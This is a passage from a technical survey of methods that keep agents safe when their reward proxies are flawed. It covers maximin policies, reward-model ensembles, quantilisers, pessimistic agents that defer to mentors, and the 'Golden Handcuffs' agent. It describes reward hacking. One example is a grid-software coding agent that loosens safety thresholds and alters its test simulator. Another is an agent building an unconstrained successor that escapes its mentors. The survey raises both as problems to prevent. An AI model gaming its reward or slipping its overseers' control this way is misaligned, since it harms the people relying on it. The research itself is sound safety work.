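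Mixing a policy with the reference policy does not make a negative guarantee positive. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to follow B or the reference policy, its proxy gain is 0.5, its divergence is 1.25 and its guarantee is −0.72, half of B's. Mixing limits the possible loss but shrinks the gain in proportion.

### Where the reference policy never goes

All three conditions on the candidates are averages over the reference policy's behaviour. A state-action pair that the reference policy never visits doesn't affect these averages, so the adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low. If the agent visits such a pair at all, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

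Rare situations are nearly as bad. Suppose the agent spends 10 per cent of its time in a situation where the reference policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time, and otherwise behaves the same way. The divergence is then about 100, and with r = 0.4 the agent could lose about nine standard deviations of reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure in language-model training, averages log(μ/μ_ref) over the agent's behaviour. It is only about 0.6 here, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself.

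The reference policy therefore needs some variety in its actions. If it never takes an action in some state, the maximin agent cannot take that action there either, however good it may be. In one task, Liu and colleagues use a reference policy that acts randomly 10 per cent of the time, to leave room for improvement.

### Experiments in five environments

Liu and colleagues used the same kinds of environment as Laidlaw and colleagues, each with a different flaw in the proxy. The traffic proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes. In a pandemic simulation where the agent sets lockdown rules, the proxy omits political costs. The glucose proxy counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. On a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, the proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. For the language model, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and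 one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

They compared their max-min method with ORPO and with ORPO*, a version that trains the discriminator for longer. This table gives average true returns:

| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
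| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

The next table gives the worst-case returns on the normalised scale, leaving out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited:

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
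| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, though ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. In the tomato task, ORPO* had the best worst case on visited pairs, but it entered unvisited pairs three times as often as max-min. Max-min is better overall than ORPO* only if the reward in unvisited pairs can fall below about −13,500.

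However, every number in the second table is negative, while the reference policy scores 0 on the same scale. An exact maximin policy could never score below 0, because the agent can always copy the reference policy. Training therefore did not find the maximin policy in any of the five environments, and the bound does not guarantee that any of these policies is an improvement. Most of them did improve the true reward used in the test, which was much less unfavourable than the worst case.

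The linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This rules out many of the strange reward functions that an unrestricted adversary could choose. When the adversary could reweight only the features in the proxy, the linear policy had a worst case of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic, the only positive guarantees in the study. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, including the political costs that the proxy omitted, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

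A designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which feature a policy is vulnerable on, although the weights can be hard to interpret. In the traffic experiment, the weight on the distance between cars fell to nearly zero during training, yet that feature had the largest weight in the final evaluation of the linear policy. This may be because the algorithm rescales the features during training.

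### Estimating the ratio and choosing r

Both methods depend on the estimated ratio between the two occupancy measures. The original ORPO updates its discriminator only a few times each time the policy changes, so the discriminator underestimates how unusual some behaviour is. Training it for longer cut the share of time that the traffic policy spent in unvisited pairs from 0.038 to 0.018 per cent, and cut the share in the tomato task by a factor of eight. Worst-case returns improved in all four environments where Liu and colleagues tried this, but true returns fell in the traffic and tomato tasks.

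Their bound on the estimation error shrinks only as n^(−1/4) for n samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator never detected an unvisited pair. They suggest it may have missed the rare ones.

The designer also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues trained policies for nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the one with the best worst-case return, a method that requires no knowledge of the true reward. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomato task and the language model. But each value of r has its own candidate set, and for a policy with a positive proxy gain, a larger r always gives a milder worst case. The comparison therefore favours larger values regardless of how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

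Across the four environments without a language model, 23 of the 36 max-min policies earned less true reward than the reference policy. At r = 0.1, the most cautious setting, this happened in all four environments. Underestimating r should only make the agent more reluctant to depart from the reference policy, so these failures probably come from training rather than from the max-min criterion.

A designer who can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs could estimate r directly. With 100 independent pairs and an estimate of 0.4, the standard 95 per cent interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55, and the cautious choice of r is 0.22. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the largest regret over all values of r, but have not tested this.

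### The starting model as a reference policy

Training a language model on human preferences is a problem with one step. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model before this training is the reference policy. For each prompt, the usual objective is

maximise over π: E[ score ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where the score comes from a reward model. In this setting β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β).

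*Correlated Proxies* also tested a chi-squared penalty here. The true score rose from 16.37 to 16.94, compared with 16.81 under the usual KL penalty. Scores also varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 under chi-squared and 0.27 under KL.

The worst-case formula also applies to a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. The divergence is then (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), whatever the scores. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve and r is 0.4:

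| Answers to choose from | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | +0.11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | −0.02 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | −1.16 |

The guarantee already no longer holds with four answers. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, choosing among sixteen answers would instead raise the true reward by an average of 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71. The worst case assumes that the proxy fails precisely among the highest-scoring answers, which describes reward hacking fairly well.

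### Combining several reward models

Developers who have several reward models can also treat disagreement between the models as a warning. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They found that the last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single game. An adversary may change how much weight each reward model gets, but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score is

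−β log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) )

where rᵢ is the score from model i. This is the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues used for robots. With a very large β it becomes the mean, and with β close to zero it becomes the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², it equals m − s²/(2β).

Take the suspect answer from before, which eight models rate at 8 and two at 0, and the sound answer that all ten rate at 6:

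| Rule | Suspect answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | 6 |
| Exact formula, β = 10 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, β = 10 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Exact formula, β = 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.5 | −3.8 | 6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 6 |

Every rule except the mean ranks the sound answer above the suspect one. When β is small, the variance penalty lowers the suspect answer's score below the lowest score that any model gave it, which no reweighting of the models could do. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71 per cent with five models.

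The adversary and the penalty on leaving the starting model use the same β here, though they need not. Each reward model on its own would multiply an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(rᵢ/β). Averaging the scores is equivalent to using the geometric mean of these factors. When the two β values match, the pessimistic formula uses their harmonic mean instead, which a single low value pulls down much further.

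### Errors that all the models share

None of these rules helps if every reward model makes the same mistake. Eisenstein et al. (2023) found such shared failures, but reported that ensembles still reduced reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning as reward models. Taking the minimum sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Kim et al. (2025) and Goel et al. (2025) found correlated failures across large language models from different families.

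Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement between the models in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the models were right. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases, so developers need outside evidence about quality.

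Risk can be high even when the models disagree little. If five models have errors with variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the expected variance among their scores is only 0.08, but the error of their average has a variance of 0.92.

The remaining error matters more when the search covers more answers. If the averaged error has variance v and follows a bell curve, the best-scoring of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias for the prompt. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors and 32 answers, the bound is 2.6 for one model and 2.0 for five. With 1,000 answers, the bound for five models rises to 2.9, so the wider search more than cancels the benefit of the ensemble.

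Afrin and Shihab also tested six ways of combining five evaluators on school mathematics problems, where exact answers are available. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. The best single evaluator picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean for 12, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 13 each. These small differences are weak evidence about which rule is best. The ensemble beat the average single evaluator by about 3 percentage points, and its scores overstated quality by less.

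Training optimises harder against the evaluators than picking from a fixed list does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgements of several evaluator models. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first. Later in training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator.

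In their language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues included an ensemble that averaged five reward models. It raised the true score from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. The ensemble also had the highest proxy score, as one would expect if the policy had exploited an error the reward models shared. But the ensemble was weak, because all five members began as the same 70-million-parameter model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, a kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues had found less useful. Liu and colleagues also used only the mean, so the result does not show how a pessimistic rule or a more varied ensemble would have done.

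Running several large reward models throughout training also takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) considers the amount prohibitive and proposes training a single reward model that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating this uncertainty and finds that the reward model's size and initialisation matter most.

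### Ensembles and the penalty for leaving the starting model

The penalty for leaving the starting model discourages any answer that the starting model would rarely give, even if all the reward models score it highly, so it can limit shared errors that an ensemble misses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that the damage from an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. For example, overrating an answer by 2 points multiplies its relative probability by an extra factor of e^(2/β), which is about 7 when β = 1 and about 3,000 when β = 0.25. The paper also proves that, as an ensemble grows, its results approach those of the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero.

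The penalty works least well against errors on answers that the starting model already gives often. Suppose a quarter of its answers are long, and training raises this to a half because every reward model overrates length. The KL divergence is only 0.14 and the chi-squared divergence 0.33, so neither penalty does much to prevent this. The reward models all agree, so a penalty on their disagreement does nothing either.

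## When the true reward function is not among the candidates

All the reward functions in a candidate set can leave out the same thing, just as all the reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent can clear its owner's desk by filing the loose papers or by shredding them. One candidate reward function mainly rewards tidiness and the other mainly rewards speed, but neither depends on whether the papers are lost. The owner's true reward function is the tidiness candidate minus 100 points if the papers are lost.

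| Policy | Tidiness candidate | Speed candidate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Shred | 9 | 9 | −91 |

Shredding is best under both candidates, so it is the Bayes-optimal policy for every prior, the maximin policy, the minimax-regret policy and the policy with the best CVaR for every tail size. Its lowest score under the candidates is 9 points and its largest regret is 0, but under the true reward function it scores −91 and has a regret of 99.

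Evidence does not help here. If the agent asks which candidate is right, it shreds the papers whatever the answer. If it watches the owner file papers, it becomes more confident in the tidiness candidate, under which filing loses 1 point instead of 5, but it still shreds.

The worst-case guarantees on value and regret also hold for every weighted average of the candidates, because value is linear and regret is convex in the reward function. If the true reward differs from some candidate by at most ε per step, the guaranteed value falls by at most ε/(1 − γ) and the largest regret rises by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, these are 10 and 20 points. The earlier regret bound for the Bayes-optimal policy divides by the prior probability of the true reward function, so it is infinite when that probability is zero.

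*If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020) lists conditions under which Goodhart's law poses little threat to an agent that averages over reward functions. The ideal reward function must be among the candidates and not have an unfairly low probability, the candidates must be on a common scale, and the agent must know about any diminishing returns. In Armstrong's example, an agent that learned to reach a red door is now in a maze with a blue door and a red window. It visits both, because the goal could be either "door" or "red object". This works only because both goals are among the agent's candidates. Armstrong adds that the agent could treat its designers' fear of Goodhart's law as evidence that one of the conditions fails.

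### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer could try to make the reward function include everything that matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate how much information this would take.

In their model, each policy leads to an outcome with some probability, and the true reward function scores each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about the true reward function, and the agent uses the message to construct a proxy. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward functions are "consequentialist", meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

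Let V₀ be the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward function. A robot running an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and does little good or harm. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V₀ and the much lower value of optimising an arbitrary goal. If optimising the best arbitrary goal yields a true reward with mean m and standard deviation s, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least this many bits about the true reward function:

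(1/p) × KL( V† ‖ m + s/2 )

The KL divergence here is between two coin flips that land heads with the two probabilities shown. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The number p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

With V† = 0.5 and m + s/2 = 0.01, the KL divergence is only 2.3 bits. But if p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. The designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the message has to identify about 1/p good ones for the agent to find one it can reach.

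The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alter the simulator. The designer could forbid both, but the paper argues that too many failures are possible to list them all in advance.

The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into known groups, with equal rewards inside each group. The same formula then holds, but p now measures how attainable the most attainable group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. This is the weakest step in the argument. If a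 capable agent could reliably reach any broad group it aimed for, such as "the grid works much as it does now", p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to 2.3 bits.

### Does the result apply to a Bayesian agent?

The theorem still applies if the agent maximises the posterior mean of the true reward instead of a single written function, as long as its posterior depends only on the designer's message. The proof itself replaces the proxy with the posterior mean given the proxy, and shows that this needs no extra information and never lowers the expected true reward.

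The theorem assumes that the proxy depends on the environment only through the true reward function, so it does not apply to an agent that also learns what people want from their behaviour or from how they have arranged the world. Such an agent could do much better. If its prior is correct and it conditions on everything it knows, its expected true reward is at least V₀, because it could always choose the policy that achieves V₀.

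In this model, the environment must contain such evidence. If the environment were independent of the true reward function, a policy chosen in ignorance would do no better on average than pursuing an arbitrary goal, and there would be no good starting point to lose. The agent in the theorem knows exactly what would happen if it did nothing useful, but does not infer that people probably like the world roughly as it is.

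This escape requires a correct prior, which the desk agent lacks. None of its candidate reward functions accounts for lost papers, so it cannot learn to value papers from seeing people keep them. The theorem doesn't directly cover maximin policies either. A maximin policy maximises the mean reward under a least favourable prior, but that prior depends on what is possible in the environment.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

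Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. They start from the uniform distribution over all policies that achieve V₀ and apply the same KL penalty as in language-model training. They set λ = 1/β, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then some proxy and some λ > 0 give an expected true reward above V₀, however few bits the designer can send.

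The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise, where η is a small positive number. As λ rises from zero, the true value at first rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. With two starting policies worth 0.4 and 0.6 and η equal to 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the gain is about 0.001λ for small λ. The theorem therefore shows that some improvement is possible, but it may be tiny. A designer also cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop, and it assumes that the proxy's errors are random, whereas the desk agent's proxy specifically overrates the worst action.

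### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more concrete way to limit optimisation, called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that trades on the stock market to make money, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution D over actions or plans that designers trust, such as what people usually do. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together have probability q under D, and samples from these in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that D ever takes.

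A quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If an action does harm c(a) ≥ 0, then

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

With q = 0.01, an expected harm of 0.0001 can rise to at most 0.01. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful or why.

Suppose the proxy for the desk task is the tidiness candidate. People file papers with varying care, so their proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 8. One time in 10,000, someone shreds the papers, which scores 9 on the proxy but has a true reward of −91.

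| q | Chance of shredding | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 3.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 7.60 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 6.97 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −1.90 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −91 |

The quantiliser with q = 0.05 gets nearly all the benefit of careful filing and rarely shreds anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also notes that the method can make a class of actions safe without anyone having to trust any particular action in it.

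### In what sense a quantiliser is worst-case optimal

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's results as a maximin problem. The true reward is U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy and I is everything it leaves out. The candidate set contains every I that is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution. This means the proxy may be too high but never too low, and the trusted behaviour does at most k points of unmeasured harm on average. The true desk reward belongs to this set with k = 0.01, even though nobody listed lost papers as a feature.

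Take any policy, and let 1/q be the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any action above its level in the base distribution. In the worst case, all the harm comes from that action, and the policy's expected harm is k/q. Among all policies with the same q, the quantiliser has the highest proxy score, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as it can. Its guarantee is therefore the best for that q:

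expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q

The maximin policy is the quantiliser whose q maximises the right-hand side, and in the desk example that q is about 0.05. The table shows actual worst cases, because all the harm comes from the highest-scoring action. This bound on average harm leads to a limit on the largest probability ratio, whereas the correlation condition in the previous section led to a penalty on chi-squared divergence.

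Any prior over I would make some single action optimal, so a Bayesian might ask why the agent should randomise. The *AISC team report* describes a project that set out to improve on quantilisers but spent most of its time on foundational questions. These included what a designer must know about the utility function for maximising its expected value to be the wrong procedure. Taylor's candidate set suggests one answer, which is that the designer may know how much harm familiar behaviour does on average but not which actions cause it. An agent that always chose one rare action might be choosing the action that causes all the harm.

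The guarantee depends on the assumption that the proxy doesn't underrate actions by much. If it can underrate them by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. If the underrating has no limit, a very good action outside the top fraction could offset severe harm from actions inside it, leaving the average under the base distribution acceptable. Carey proves that when the underrating is unlimited but the overrating is not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation. When both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

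### What a quantiliser needs and gives up

The designer needs an estimate of k to choose q, but a rough one may be enough. In the desk example, a designer who underestimated k by a factor of 100 would choose q = 0.005 and still average about 6.0 points. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing q from a bound on how well the proxy generalises, so that the agent optimises less in unfamiliar situations.

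The base distribution is harder to obtain. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is an obvious source, but only for tasks that people have done. The safety of an action can also depend on who takes it. A person may make one large trade a year without harm, but thousands of copies of an agent making the same trade at once could move the market.

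Designers also have to apply the method to whole plans. If an agent quantilises each of 100 steps separately with q = 0.9, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent may therefore carry out a plan that is very rare under the base distribution, even though each step looks cautious.

The limit on rare actions applies to good ones too. If people would find a brilliant plan one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most one time in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting optimisation this generally would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere. The paper suggests limiting the planning horizon instead.

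Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. A car had to reach a finish line but earned proxy reward for moving to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned proxy reward for leaning forwards. In a pinball game, the proxy reward was the score, which players could raise in a way the designer did not want, by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

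In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the proxy got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilisers did better. With q = 0.01, the quantilisers did substantially better than plain imitation for the hopping robot, but somewhat worse for the car and for pinball, the only task in which the theory gives them a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain the weaker results. The best 1 per cent of demonstrations were about 38 for the hopping robot, but only 9 for the car and 4 for pinball.

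### Pessimism over many models of the world

Another approach is to make the candidate set so large that, for anything the agent might do for the first time, some candidate predicts disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a countable set of world models. Each model predicts observations and rewards, and its predictions may depend on the whole history. Unlike most agents discussed so far, this one sees a reward after every step and updates the models' probabilities accordingly.

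At each step, the agent collects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. This is the maximin criterion applied to a candidate set that shrinks and grows with the evidence. Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, arguing that one of them is always optimal. That is true for a single model, but the left-or-right example shows that it can fail for the worst case over several. Their safety theorem does not depend on this claim.

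A purely pessimistic agent would never try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide when to do so, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and computes the mentor's value under them. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

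Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter assume that the true ones never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within set limits of time and memory. With at least the following probability, the agent itself never causes E for the first time:

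1 − (1 − β)/(c w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is a positive constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a model that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. If E is "the papers go into the shredder", this model fits all the data perfectly until someone shreds something. Its probability therefore remains c times that of the true model, and if β is high enough, the agent always takes it into account. Any plan that involves shredding then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor, even if the designer never mentioned papers.

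The required β can be very close to 1. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the probability of failure below 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because it makes the true model more probable.

Despite its pessimism, the agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

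### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without a worst-case calculation. Their agent maximises expected value, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number, even though the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from changing its behaviour and, according to its prior, could lose a lot.

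In an earlier example, a designer could make an agent careful by adding a candidate with a terrible invented loss, but had to decide which action to attach the loss to. Here the prior attaches it to every new event that a short program can describe. If no mentor is already in control at step t, the agent does the following, with values scaled to lie between −L and 1:

1. If the highest expected value it can achieve is −1 or less, it lets a mentor choose this action.
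2. With probability t^(−1/3), it draws a mentor at random and hands over control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

The low-value rule is there for safety, and the random handovers let the agent learn what the mentors can achieve.

The capability theorem bounds the agent's shortfall, which is how far its value is below the best mentor's at each step, or zero if it is not below. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) ln T, so their expected average goes to zero. The comparison excludes mentors whose chance of being drawn is too small. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is again the prior probability of the true environment.

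By the safety theorem, there is a constant b such that, if the shortest program that recognises an event E has K(E) bits and

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + b),

then the agent never causes E while optimising unless a mentor has already caused it.

The proof again uses models that fit all the past data. In each, a short program reads the history, and the reward becomes −L forever once the program halts. For example, the program "halt the first time papers go into the shredder" makes shredding a possible disaster. If such models have total probability x, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)x. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent lowers this bound to −1, which is enough to trigger a handover.

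The protection weakens as E recurs, because "the first time" is easier to specify than "the 37th time". If L is 1,000 times 2^(K(E) + b), the agent cannot cause E while optimising until the mentors have caused it 36 times.

Compared with the 2020 agent, this one can learn from several mentors and has a bound on how fast it learns. Its safety condition also does not depend on the probability of the true environment.

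### What the handcuffs cost

A more complicated event requires a much larger L. Ignoring b, an event that takes 20 bits to describe requires an L of about a million, and one that takes 100 bits requires about 10³⁰. Each extra bit doubles L. The main terms of the capability bound grow with L², so they become four times as large, and the agent may need 64 times as many steps to reach the same average shortfall. With one mentor, L = 1,000 and ln(1/w) = 10, the bound becomes informative only after about 10²³ steps. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but nobody has tested the agent experimentally.

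The random handovers also take a long time to become rare. After a million steps with γ = 0.99, the agent acts on its own for about 100 steps between handovers, but each handover lasts about 230 steps. The mentors therefore still choose about 70 per cent of the actions. After a billion steps, they choose about 26 per cent.

The prior covers every computable environment, which largely removes the problem of a missing candidate but also makes the agent impossible to compute. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, since some researchers think they already favor simple explanations, as the prior does. But an approximation might lack the guarantee, because the proof requires the prior to give some weight to every short program.

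The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If curing a disease would be a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor can bring about, the same constraint prevents the agent from doing it too. More capable mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe, even in situations they did not create, because a mentor takes over wherever the agent's earlier actions have led.

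Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. Building the first successor would be unprecedented, so a large enough L should prevent it if a short program can recognise a successor. But it may be hard to write a program that distinguishes a successor from the ordinary software the mentors write every day.
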